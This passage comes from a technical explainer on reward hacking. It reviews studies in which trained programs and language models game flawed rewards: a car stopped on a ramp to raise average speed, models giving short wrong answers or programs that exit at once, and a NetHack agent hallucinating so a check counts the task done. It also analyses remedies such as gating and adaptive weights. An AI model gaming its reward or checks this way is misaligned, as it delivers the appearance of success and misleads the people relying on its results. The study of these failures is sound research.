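Pan and colleagues sorted the faults into three types. A reward with a wrong weight contains the right metrics but gives them the wrong relative importance, as with the pump's penalty weight of 1. A reward with a wrong metric uses a different quantity for the same concept, as when the pump team scores motor speed instead of noise. A reward with too narrow a scope measures the right thing in only some of the places or times that matter. If a city monitors speeds only on its highways, a traffic program can push congestion onto local streets.

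| Simulation | Fault in the reward | Type | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Wrong weight | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Wrong weight | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Wrong metric | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Narrow scope | Yes, suddenly |
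| COVID | Penalises health costs too little | Wrong weight | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Wrong metric | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Wrong weight | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Wrong metric | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost to the patient | Wrong metric | Yes, without a sudden change |

The true reward fell in one of the four wrong-weight cases and in four of the other five. Nine cases are too few to show that a wrong weight is the milder fault. If five harmful cases were scattered at random among the nine, a split at least this lopsided in the same direction would occur one time in six. The researchers also chose how far to distort each weight, and a different choice could have given a different count. For the pump, a penalty weight of 3.5 puts B ahead of A, but a weight of 3.7 doesn't.

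Some of the entries marked "No" are also less safe than they look. The table records what happened as the networks grew. When Pan and colleagues instead trained a Riverraid program for longer on the reward that gave smooth movement too little weight, the true reward rose with the faulty one for a while and then fell. The acceleration entry is also doubtful. For a separate test of programs that detect bad behaviour, one of the researchers judged seven of ten traffic programs problematic. All ten had learned in the merging simulation from a wrong-weight reward, which appears to be the one that penalises acceleration too little.

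### The merging car

In the best-known of the nine cases, cars join a highway from a ramp. The true reward includes average commute time, and the faulty reward uses average speed instead. Fast traffic normally means short commutes, so the two seem interchangeable. Programs with small networks learned to merge the computer-driven car, which slowed highway traffic slightly. Programs with larger networks learned to stop it on the ramp. Highway cars greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to brake, so the average speed rose even though the stopped car never got onto the highway.

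A plan can have a higher average speed than another and also a longer average commute time. In an invented example, 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 27 metres a second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 30, and the average speed is higher, at 28.6. Over 3 kilometres, every car takes 111 seconds under the merging plan. Under the other plan, 20 cars take 100 seconds, but if the stopped car waits ten minutes, the average is at least 124. A longer wait raises the average commute time further but doesn't lower the average speed, because the stopped car's speed is still zero.

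In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size because the larger network had switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. It makes small trials a poor guide to how larger networks will behave. A team that saw the car merge in trials of three small networks would have no trend to extrapolate, because the merging doesn't gradually get worse as networks grow before it stops.

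Checking the correlation between the faulty reward and the true one would not have given much warning either. Pan and colleagues measured it over 30 runs of each program they checked. It was positive in most cases, including some where the true reward later fell, and negative only for the reward that used average speed for merging traffic. The correlation was usually lower after training than before, since training moves a program towards situations in which the two rewards disagree.

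Whether the other cases count as harmful depends more on what the researchers took the true objective to be. In the COVID simulation, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, before intensive care units showed signs of strain. It kept both infections and average restrictions low, but the true reward also penalizes restrictions that are politically unpopular because people can't yet see a reason for them. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. The true reward is based on the patient's expected bill, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. One avoided visit would pay for about 4,200 units, but the extra insulin still cost more than it saved. A patient with good insurance might well prefer the treatment that scores worse on this true reward.

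### Language models with several rewards

By 2026, researchers were finding similar failures in language models trained on several rewards at once. Most of these experiments used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and a program gives each a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and the others less likely.

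In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small openly available model, on 10,000 mathematics problems. Each answer could earn up to one point for being correct, one for following a set layout and one for length. An answer kept the full length point up to 2,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) and lost it gradually between 2,800 and 3,000. A correct solution of 2,700 tokens in the set layout would have earned all three points, so the model did not have to choose between them.

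When accuracy, layout and length had equal weights, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between training steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined reward for layout and length rose from 1.187 to 1.883, and this gain of about 0.70 more than offset the loss of 0.17 on accuracy. The model's answers had become very short and neatly formatted, and most of them were wrong.

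The failure then reinforced itself. When all eight answers in a group are wrong, their accuracy scores are identical, so only layout and length can separate their rewards. The fewer correct answers the model writes, the more often this happens, and the less it can learn about answering correctly.

Yuan and colleagues compared fixed equal weights with their own method, which adjusts the weights during training. The scores below are out of 100 and averaged over three sets of competition problems.

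| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | Layout | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Training with fixed weights made the model worse at mathematics than it had been before any training. Yet the last column, an unweighted average that the paper reports as "Overall", ranks this model above the more accurate one. The highest overall score, 80.74, went to a model trained with another weighting method, whose accuracy of 51.15 was also below the untrained model's. Averaging the metrics with equal weights repeats the mistake in the reward, so the mistake is visible in the accuracy column but not in the average.

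The damage did not occur in every case. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base started at an accuracy of only 8.49 and improved to 15.87 with the same equal weights and to 18.60 with adaptive ones. For chatbot replies scored on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, fixed weights worked nearly as well as adaptive ones, with overall scores of 78.92 and 79.50 respectively. Scores for these three qualities are highly correlated, which fits Williams's earlier finding that the combining rule made little difference to such qualities.

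The same trade-off appeared when models answered questions from supplied documents. On one set of questions, equal weights raised Qwen's citation score from 38.99 to 44.62, while its correctness fell from 22.17 to 18.00. In one example, a model cited a document naming the person the question asked about and wrote a fluent paragraph about his government department, but didn't name him.

### Adjusting the weights as training goes on

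Yuan and colleagues' method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), gives more weight to a reward that is lower than the others, that varies a lot, or that has stopped improving. For each reward it computes a number for each of these signs, multiplies the three numbers together, and rescales the results so that the weights average 1. The number for a low reward is

$$S_i = \ln\left(1 + e^{\,k(\bar\mu - \mu_i)}\right),$$

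where $\mu_i$ is the recent average of reward $i$, $\bar\mu$ is the mean of those averages, and $k$ is 5 in the mathematics experiment.

If we take the averages at step 40 and treat layout and length as equal, at 0.94 each, with accuracy at 0.09, then $S$ is 2.90 for accuracy and 0.22 for each of the others, ignoring the other two signs. The weights are then about 2.61, 0.20 and 0.20. A wrong answer that is short and tidy would earn 0.39 instead of 2, and a correct answer that is neither tidy nor short enough would earn 2.61 instead of 1, so the correct answer would now score higher.

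Yuan and colleagues also tried a larger fixed weight on accuracy, 1.5 compared with 0.75 for each of the others. Accuracy improved to 45.92, still well below the untrained model. With these weights, the wrong but tidy answer and the correct but untidy one both earn 1.5, so the model still had no reason to prefer the correct one. A weight above 1.5 would have broken the tie, but they report no run with one. When they started from the same 1.5 and let AMRP adjust the weights, accuracy reached 57.39.

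The size of AMRP's advantage is less certain than its direction. The main results come from single training runs, and the score of 60.72 came from the best of about a dozen settings that Yuan and colleagues tried on the same test problems. The worst setting scored 54.45, slightly below the untrained model, but every setting beat fixed equal weights by a wide margin.

### Why the easier reward wins

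Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. Their simplified model has a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary one, such as brevity, each worth 0 or 1. The program can behave in one of three ways. The shortcut always earns the auxiliary reward and also earns the primary one with probability $\eta$. The thorough approach earns both with probability $\eta$. When it doesn't earn both, it earns the primary reward alone with probability $\rho$ and otherwise earns nothing. The third behaviour always earns nothing.

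Suppose the combining rule $f$ treats the two rewards alike, as an equal-weight sum does. The shortcut's expected reward then exceeds that of the thorough approach by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\bigl[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\bigr].$$

For example, if the rule is a plain sum with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the shortcut always earns 1 for brevity and averages 0.1 for correctness, a total of 1.10. The thorough approach is correct with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 and brief with probability 0.1, so it averages 1.01 and sometimes earns nothing. The difference is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09, which matches the formula. A program that is right 10 per cent of the time therefore outscores, on average, one that is right 91 per cent of the time.

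Li and colleagues prove that if $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, a program trained with GRPO under any such rule will end up using the shortcut almost all the time, whatever behaviour it starts with. Early progress can be misleading. In a calculation with the figures above, the program initially used the thorough approach 45 per cent of the time and the shortcut 5 per cent. The thorough approach became more common at first, but the shortcut then overtook it and reached 99 per cent after about 10,000 updates.

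The proof covers only two yes-or-no rewards and three fixed behaviours, and it assumes that the shortcut earns its reward every time. It follows the average update instead of the random updates of real training, and it describes only where training ends up. The result is bad only if the designers care more about the primary reward. If they valued brevity as much as correctness, the shortcut would be the right choice. When the true objective is a weighted sum with weights $w_P > w_A$, the takeover counts as reward hacking exactly when $\rho w_P > w_A$.

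### When a lower weight only buys time

Giving brevity less weight helps only on questions that the thorough approach solves often enough. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and no answer can be both correct and brief. The thorough approach then earns more on average than the shortcut if it solves the question more than one time in nine. On harder questions it earns less, so brevity would need an even smaller weight, and no positive weight is small enough for every question.

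GRPO adds a further difficulty. Because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the size of the brevity weight has no effect when no answer in the group is correct. If all eight answers to a hard question are wrong and only one is short, a brevity weight of 1 gives the short answer a reward of 1 and the others 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331, so the short answer scores (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = 2.65. With a weight of 0.1, the reward, the average and the standard deviation all shrink tenfold, and the score is still 2.65.

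Li and colleagues tested this with a reward that gives a point for any negative final answer, imitating a flaw in a grading program. Only about 5 per cent of the problems have negative answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on this reward. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but by the end of training the model gave nearly 100 per cent negative answers at every weight. Correctness was 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.31 for a model trained on correctness alone. The larger Qwen3-4B did not collapse at a weight of 0.1, possibly because it solves more problems and so has fewer groups without a correct answer. A weight that works for one model may therefore fail for another. They did not test weights below 0.1.

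### Paying the bonus only for correct answers

Li and colleagues' own remedy is a gate. An answer earns credit for brevity only if it is correct:

$$M = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}.$$

Here $R_P$ is the primary reward, $R_A$ is the auxiliary reward and $\lambda$ is the size of the bonus. With $\lambda = 1$, the value used in the experiments, a correct short answer earns 1, a correct long answer earns 0.5 and any wrong answer earns 0. Unlike the pass-or-fail gate for the pump, this gate still rewards an answer that meets the main requirement but misses the other.

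The comparison with other rules used Qwen3-4B, and answers under 200 tokens earned a brevity point. In the table, pass@4 is the share of new problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Rule (Qwen3-4B, brevity reward) | pass@4 | Average length (tokens) | Share of answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
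| Equal-weight sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| Smaller of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 0.222 | 9 | 0.206 |
| Each reward standardised separately | 0.217 | 9 | 0.202 |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

Models trained with five different reward rules all learned the same nine-token guess, which was right about a fifth of the time. The model trained with the gate kept most of the accuracy achieved by rewarding correctness alone, and its answers were 44 per cent shorter. The five failing models still beat the untrained one on pass@4, so their lower accuracy on this task came from failing to learn rather than from forgetting.

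The failure of the smaller-of-two rule is the most surprising, since it gives no reward for a wrong short answer. But it also gives none for a correct long answer, so a model that can solve a problem only at length earns nothing, while a guess sometimes earns a reward. The rule is meant to produce answers that are both correct and short, yet the gate produced more of these, 33 per cent against about 21 per cent for the smaller-of-two rule. As with the fusion controllers that trained on a narrow scale from the start, a reward that is zero for partial success can leave a search stuck far from the best score possible under that reward.

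Code-writing showed the same pattern. Qwen3-4B was trained on an equal-weight sum of correctness and speed, where programs earned the speed point by finishing within 3 milliseconds. No correct program in the set could run that fast, and the model wrote programs that exited immediately. Its pass@4 was 0.108, compared with 0.593 when trained on correctness alone and 0.585 when trained with the gate.

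Li and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, the gate leads to the thorough approach for any positive $\lambda$, as long as that approach sometimes succeeds. The proof assumes that the thorough approach earns both rewards as often as the shortcut does. This is doubtful for brevity, because a long solution can't earn the brevity reward. Suppose a guess is correct 20 per cent of the time and a full solution, always too long, 35 per cent. With $\lambda = 1$, the guess earns 0.20 on average and the solution 0.35 / 2 = 0.175, so guessing is rewarded more. In this example, the bonus $\lambda$ has to be below 0.75 for the solution to win. The gate is much less sensitive than an ordinary weight, but the team still has to choose the size of the bonus with some care.

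### Which reward comes first?

Gating on the wrong reward is worse than not gating at all. If brevity were the primary reward and correctness the bonus, a short wrong answer would earn 0.5 and a long correct one would earn nothing. Most designers know which of their rewards matters most and can name it as the primary one.

Li and colleagues propose a test for choosing which reward to make primary. They train a copy of the model briefly on each reward alone, measure how far its writing has moved from the original model's, and make the reward with the smallest movement primary. They reason that an exploitable reward pulls the model towards something it almost never wrote before, such as a bare guess. In their experiments, the auxiliary rewards moved the models between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did, so the test picked correctness every time.

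They caution that a small movement does not guarantee that a reward matches the true objective. For example, suppose a third reward gives a point for answering in English, which the model already does every time. Training on that reward changes nothing, so the test would make it the primary reward. Correctness and brevity would then both be bonuses, and if the bonuses were equal, a wrong short answer would score as much as a correct long one.

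### A search agent with five reward terms

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes the same problem from a product developer's perspective. Verma was training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool. Training with a reward for correctness alone had stalled, so Verma added terms to encourage the behaviour of a good researcher. The new reward was a weighted sum of five terms. One rewarded correctness, measured by word overlap with the reference answer, and another rewarded basing the answer on the retrieved text. The other three penalised the number of searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

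At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to 26.8 per cent of questions it had not trained on. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and 88 per cent of answers counted as grounded in the retrieved text, but the share of exactly right answers had fallen to 19.9 per cent. The agent was making about one search per question, but Verma notes elsewhere that some questions need two or three, so the penalty on searches may have caused part of the fall.

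At step 1,302 the run broke down completely, with answers so long that they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run broke down again at step 1,416. According to the text, reward and accuracy diverged at step 1,302, but the figures show that accuracy had already been falling for at least several hundred steps. Verma would have caught the divergence earlier by plotting accuracy on new questions next to the training reward.

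Verma's repair was also a gate:

$$M = F + F\,\sigma(F) \times (\text{bonus} - \text{penalties}), \qquad \sigma(F) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}.$$

$F$ is the correctness score, from 0 to 1. The factor $F\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a fully right one, so the other terms count for more as the answer improves. Because the factor rises smoothly, the agent has some reason to search well even when its answer is partly correct.

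But this gate removes penalties as well as bonuses from wrong answers, so a wrong answer earns 0 whether it came after one pointless search or twenty. Large penalties could also make a correct answer score below a wrong one. A fully correct answer earns 1 + 0.73 × (bonus − penalties), which is negative if the penalties exceed the bonus by more than 1.37. A team using this formula should cap the penalties below that figure.

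Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking, and also tested versions of the design with parts removed. Without the gate, the agent did not collapse but did worse. With correctness as the only reward, it collapsed at around step 600 and made many needless searches. These tests support the gate only loosely, since they come from one project and several other tests were unfinished. The run without the grounding bonus ran out of memory, Verma paused the run without the search penalty, and the run without the repetition penalty had not started.

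### Comparing the remedies

Results for rewarding correctness alone conflict. It was the safest reward in Li and colleagues' experiments, but training with it collapsed in Verma's. Verma suggests that several different terms keep a program learning because they don't all stop giving useful comparisons at once. The tasks also differ. A mathematics problem needs one answer, whereas a search agent makes a series of decisions, and it is hard to tell from a correctness score at the end which of them were good. Extra terms may be worth their risk for search agents but not for mathematics problems.

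The papers also report different results from standardising each reward separately before adding them, which is meant to make a rare correct answer stand out however much the answers vary in other ways. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiment, one such method, GDPO, raised accuracy with equal weights from 37.53 to 52.54. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a similar method, MO-GRPO, collapsed along with the other methods. Unlike MO-GRPO, GDPO standardises the combined score as well, but the difference between the brevity rewards probably matters more. Yuan and colleagues' reward allowed 2,800 tokens, enough for most full solutions, and Li and colleagues' allowed 200. Li and colleagues' calculations also suggest this explanation. Their theorem doesn't cover separate standardisation, and in their simplified model MO-GRPO led to the thorough approach when the two rewards were compatible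 often enough. With $\rho = 0.9$ and the same starting behaviour as before, it led to the shortcut at $\eta = 0.1$ and the thorough approach at $\eta = 0.2$.

The training algorithm may matter as much as the weights. Yuan and colleagues also trained with PPO, an older method that uses a second network to estimate how well an answer should score, whereas GRPO compares answers within a group. With the same equal weights, accuracy under PPO was 54.34, close to that of the untrained model. These weights lowered accuracy by 18 points with GRPO and by fewer than 2 with PPO. Booth and colleagues also found that a reward that suits one algorithm can fail with another.

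None of these papers directly compares adaptive weights with a gate, but the two should fail in different cases. AMRP raises the weight of whichever reward lags behind, which assumes that every reward is worth increasing. It would probably first raise the weight of the flawed reward for negative answers, because the untrained models earned that reward less than 1 per cent of the time. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't check whether the rewards themselves are sound. New weights also can't help when a group has no correct answers, at least under GRPO, because the correctness rewards are all zero and stay zero at any weight.

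A gate handles both of these cases, since a negative or short answer earns nothing unless it is correct. But if the model is almost never correct on a task, the gate withholds all the rewards, and the model learns nothing from any of the terms. Verma recommends first training such a model on worked examples, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions. AMRP has an advantage when no reward clearly comes first, as with helpfulness and coherence, because a gate would force the designers to invent a ranking.

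The pump team has several primary requirements, but Li and colleagues designed their gate for a single primary reward and left the case of several to future work. The team could treat passing all three tests as the primary reward and lower mass as the bonus, and again score failing designs by their total shortfall. That would rule out B and C, but D would still win until the team adds wall thickness to the reward.

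## How search exploits what the specification leaves out

Design D beats A on flow, noise and mass, so no merit function that rewards only those three metrics can rank A above D. When the team adds the missing metric, wall thickness, with a minimum of 1.0 millimetre, D's wall margin is −0.8 and the smallest-margin rule selects A.

A thin wall could be a coincidence in a list of four pumps, but a search through thousands favours thin walls because they free up mass. D weighs 0.4 kilograms less than A, and if the wall accounts for all of that, each tenth of a millimetre removed saves 22 grams. The search can leave the pump lighter, or use those grams for padding that reduces noise or a larger motor that moves more water. A thinner wall therefore helps with all three metrics, and a merit function without a wall term doesn't penalize it.

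### Trading away what the merit function omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this trade-off in a general model. The designers care about several attributes and want more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. The designers can specify only some of the attributes, and a program keeps increasing a proxy that depends only on those.

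Their first theorem is that if the program settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose one of these attributes were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free resources that the program could use to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

Their example is a content recommendation system. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four scores, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is straightforward to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and quality in the proxy. The table follows an invented path on which the two rewarded scores stay equal, the two omitted scores stay equal and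 no score can fall below zero.

| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together, so an early check would find nothing wrong. After that, diversity and well-being fall by more and more for each unit the proxy gains. In the last step, the proxy gains 0.14 while diversity and well-being fall by a combined 2.

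The second theorem gives two conditions under which true value can fall without limit. The first is that, for every level of true value, however low, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If both conditions hold, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually takes the true value below any given level. If the first condition fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy that a program can maximise while repeatedly returning to an acceptable state.

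Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition, given some technical assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained per unit of resource spent on it. Each attribute's sensitivity must never rise as the attribute grows, and must shrink towards zero. The attributes must also contribute separately to the true value and to the use of resources, and raising any of them must always use at least some minimum amount of resources.

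The pump fits only part of this model. A wall can't be thinner than zero, and a cracked pump is no worse than useless, so the loss is limited. The model also assumes that every attribute draws on the same budget, which isn't always true of real designs. The specification omits colour, for example, but painting the pump an ugly colour makes it no lighter or quieter, so the search doesn't favour doing so. An omitted requirement is at risk when giving it up improves something that the merit function rewards.

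### Holding still or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two repairs. One is to hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, as long as the proxy scores the remaining attributes as the designers would. The pump team could start from A, freeze the walls, seals and materials, and let the search change only the motor and the rotor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

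The other repair is to change the proxy as the search proceeds, always rewarding the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. In the recommendation example, an attribute with score *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). At the start of the path, revenue has a sensitivity of 0.5 and diversity 0.07, so the designers are right to reward revenue. The search should stop when every score reaches 5, because every sensitivity is then 0.1.

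Improvement is guaranteed only if the steps are small and the program wastes nothing. A wasteful program might destroy most of the diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the designers can guarantee no better result than they would get by switching it off immediately. If they combine the two repairs, rewarding only the most and the least sensitive attribute at each step and holding all the others constant, the process converges on the best possible state.

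All of this requires the designers to know how much they would gain from attributes outside the proxy. The model limits how many attributes they can include in the proxy, but not how many they can see. If a team has never thought about wall thickness, the second repair won't help until someone notices the wall in an intermediate design.

### Designs with no reserve

A new threshold stops the search from going below it but doesn't reward exceeding it. Suppose the pump team adds the wall threshold and rewards low mass among the pumps that pass. Starting from pump A, the search can thin the wall from 2.0 to 1.0 millimetres and save 220 grams. Pump A is also 2 decibels quieter than required. If each decibel of quietening takes 50 grams of padding, removing the excess padding saves 100 grams. A smaller motor that moves 10 litres a minute instead of 11 might save another 80 grams.

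The resulting pump weighs 1.5 kilograms instead of 1.9. It moves exactly 10 litres a minute, makes exactly 60 decibels of noise and has a wall exactly 1.0 millimetre thick. It passes every test in simulation. If independent errors in simulation and manufacturing give it an even chance of passing each of the flow, noise and thickness tests, only one finished pump in eight will pass all three. With a margin of two standard deviations on each test, about 93 in 100 would pass.

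This outcome is normal for a search that works well. Removing any reserve that adds mass makes the design lighter, so the best design by this merit function has no such reserve. The Lagrange multipliers described earlier show where this happens, because a threshold has a positive multiplier only if the design meets it exactly.

An engineer who sets a minimum wall thickness of 1.0 millimetre probably expects walls of 1.5 or 2, but a search given that minimum returns 1.0. The threshold should therefore be a value that the team would be content to receive, with the expected errors already allowed for. Alternatively, the smallest-margin rule directly rewards reserve beyond the thresholds, though only on the listed tests.

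### Picking the luckiest error

The search also favours designs that the simulation overrates. Suppose the team simulates a batch of pumps that all actually make 61 decibels of noise, one more than the limit. As before, the simulation's errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.8 decibels. The team picks the pump with the lowest simulated noise.

| Pumps simulated (invented) | Average error of the winner, in standard deviations | Average reading of the winner (dB) |
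|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 61.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 59.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 59.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 58.4 |

Every pump in the table fails to meet the limit. But when the team chooses from ten pumps, the winner's simulated reading meets the limit on average, and when it chooses from a thousand, the winner's reading beats the limit by an average of 1.6 decibels. Although the simulation is right on average for each pump, it tends to flatter the winner because the team selects that pump partly for its error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimiser's curse.

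Picking the lowest reading is still sensible when the errors are equally large for every design. The mistake is to believe the reading. A standard correction moves it towards the average of the candidates:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{reading} - \text{average}).$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the designs' true values and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. Early in a search, the pumps might average 65 decibels with a true spread of 3. A reading of 58 then gives an estimate of 58.5, so the correction is small. Late in the search, the remaining pumps might average 60.5 with a true spread of 0.4, and the same reading gives an estimate of 60.0. As the search converges, the final choices depend more on luck because the true differences between designs shrink while the errors stay the same size.

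Repeating the same simulation may not help, because many simulators return the same error every time. The team needs a test whose errors are independent of the first simulation's. The simulator's errors also tend to be similar for similar pumps, so luck has less effect on the choice among a thousand near-copies than the table suggests.

Errors do more damage when they are larger for some types of design than for others. Suppose the team simulates 1,000 conventional pumps with a typical error of 0.5 decibels and 1,000 unusual ones with a typical error of 2. The unusual pumps are really 3 decibels louder. The largest underestimate is about 1.6 decibels among the conventional pumps and about 6.5 among the unusual ones. The quietest-seeming unusual pump therefore appears nearly 2 decibels quieter than its conventional rival, and the search selects it.

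### Designs that fit the simulator's mistakes

Simulator errors are usually larger for unusual designs, because engineers check simulators against things that people have built. The errors can also all be in the same direction. If a simulator is too optimistic throughout some region of designs, each step further into the region raises the merit, so the search can get there without relying on chance.

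Suppose the pump simulation treats the wall as perfectly rigid, which is a reasonable shortcut at 2 millimetres. At 0.2 millimetres, a real wall would shake with the motor and radiate sound, so D might make 65 decibels instead of the predicted 57. D would then fail the noise test, which was on the list from the start. A strength requirement would remove D anyway, but it would not correct the noise calculation, and the simulation would also underestimate the noise of the next thin-walled pump that was strong enough to pass.

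Sometimes the fault lies in the program that checks whether the task is complete. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from the computer game *NetHack*, in which a program had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down in a dungeon. It passed the check in an unprecedented 40 per cent of attempts, but it never left the first level. Instead, it killed a monster called a yellow mould and ate it. In the game this causes hallucinations, during which every monster keeps changing its appearance. Often a monster next to the player eventually looked like the Oracle, and the check counted the task as complete.

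Earlier programs had not found this loophole. The researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more widely and so reached rarer parts of the game. A check that has worked for years with weaker searches may therefore fail with a stronger one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a similar surprise with a simulated running robot that researchers had long used. A program taught the robot to cartwheel, and the robot outdid earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

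### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

Skalse and colleagues were the first to define reward hacking formally. They compare policies, which are complete ways of behaving, by the total reward $J$ that each can expect. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy is hackable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Ties don't count. In the pump example, the merit based on three margins is hackable because it ranks D above A.

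One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares about each room equally, so the true value is the number of clean rooms. One proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, and another rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom.

| Rooms cleaned | Attic proxy | Attic and bedroom proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 |
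| Attic and bedroom | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The attic proxy is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would rather have the two rooms clean. The proxy for two rooms is unhackable because it never reverses the owner's preference. Even so, the robot may leave the kitchen dirty forever, since this proxy gives the last two rows the same score.

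Small changes in the true values can make an unhackable proxy hackable. A proxy that assigns 1 to each clean room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning only the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a designer can leave out details as long as all of them together matter less than any single detail the proxy keeps.

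Their main theorem is far more restrictive. If a robot may choose its actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. The two-room proxy, which was safe for definite choices, becomes hackable when the robot can randomise. Suppose one robot cleans the attic 60 per cent of the time and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic 50 per cent of the time and the kitchen always. The proxy scores them 0.6 and 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5.

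The theorem holds because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two of these sums rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. The robot can always make that change when its action probabilities can vary freely. The theorem still holds if the designers consider only policies that earn nearly the highest proxy reward, or only policies with almost no randomness.

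### What the theorem means for a real search

That freedom to vary the probabilities makes the theorem strong but limits its practical use. But for a finite list of policies that differ in what they do, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always a nontrivial, unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. The pump team chooses from a finite list, because it can't buy a pump that is 60 per cent B and 40 per cent C.

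The definition also counts every reversal, even if the loss is tiny or no search would find it. A reward for washing dishes gives no credit for solving climate change, so a policy that solved it would count as a reversal, but a robot is very unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work might count only losses above a certain size or weight reversals by how likely a search is to find them. They also say that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

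*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) has a similar gap between the worst case and the likely one. It proves that if its condition on proxies allows any error, however small, a catastrophic proxy can satisfy it. The proof constructs one that differs from the true values only in a very small region around the worst possible state. The paper says that this proxy is not particularly natural and that most natural proxies can be expected to be well aligned, but it does not prove the second claim.

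Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is closer to engineering because it includes the reason a search moves towards bad designs, which is that those designs free up resources. None of these results shows how often real searches go wrong. Finding that out requires looking at particular fields.

### Airfoils between the sampled speeds

Designers want an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, to have low drag across a range of flight conditions. Each simulation covers one condition, so a search usually minimises the drag at a few of them. These metrics leave out the drag at all the conditions in between.

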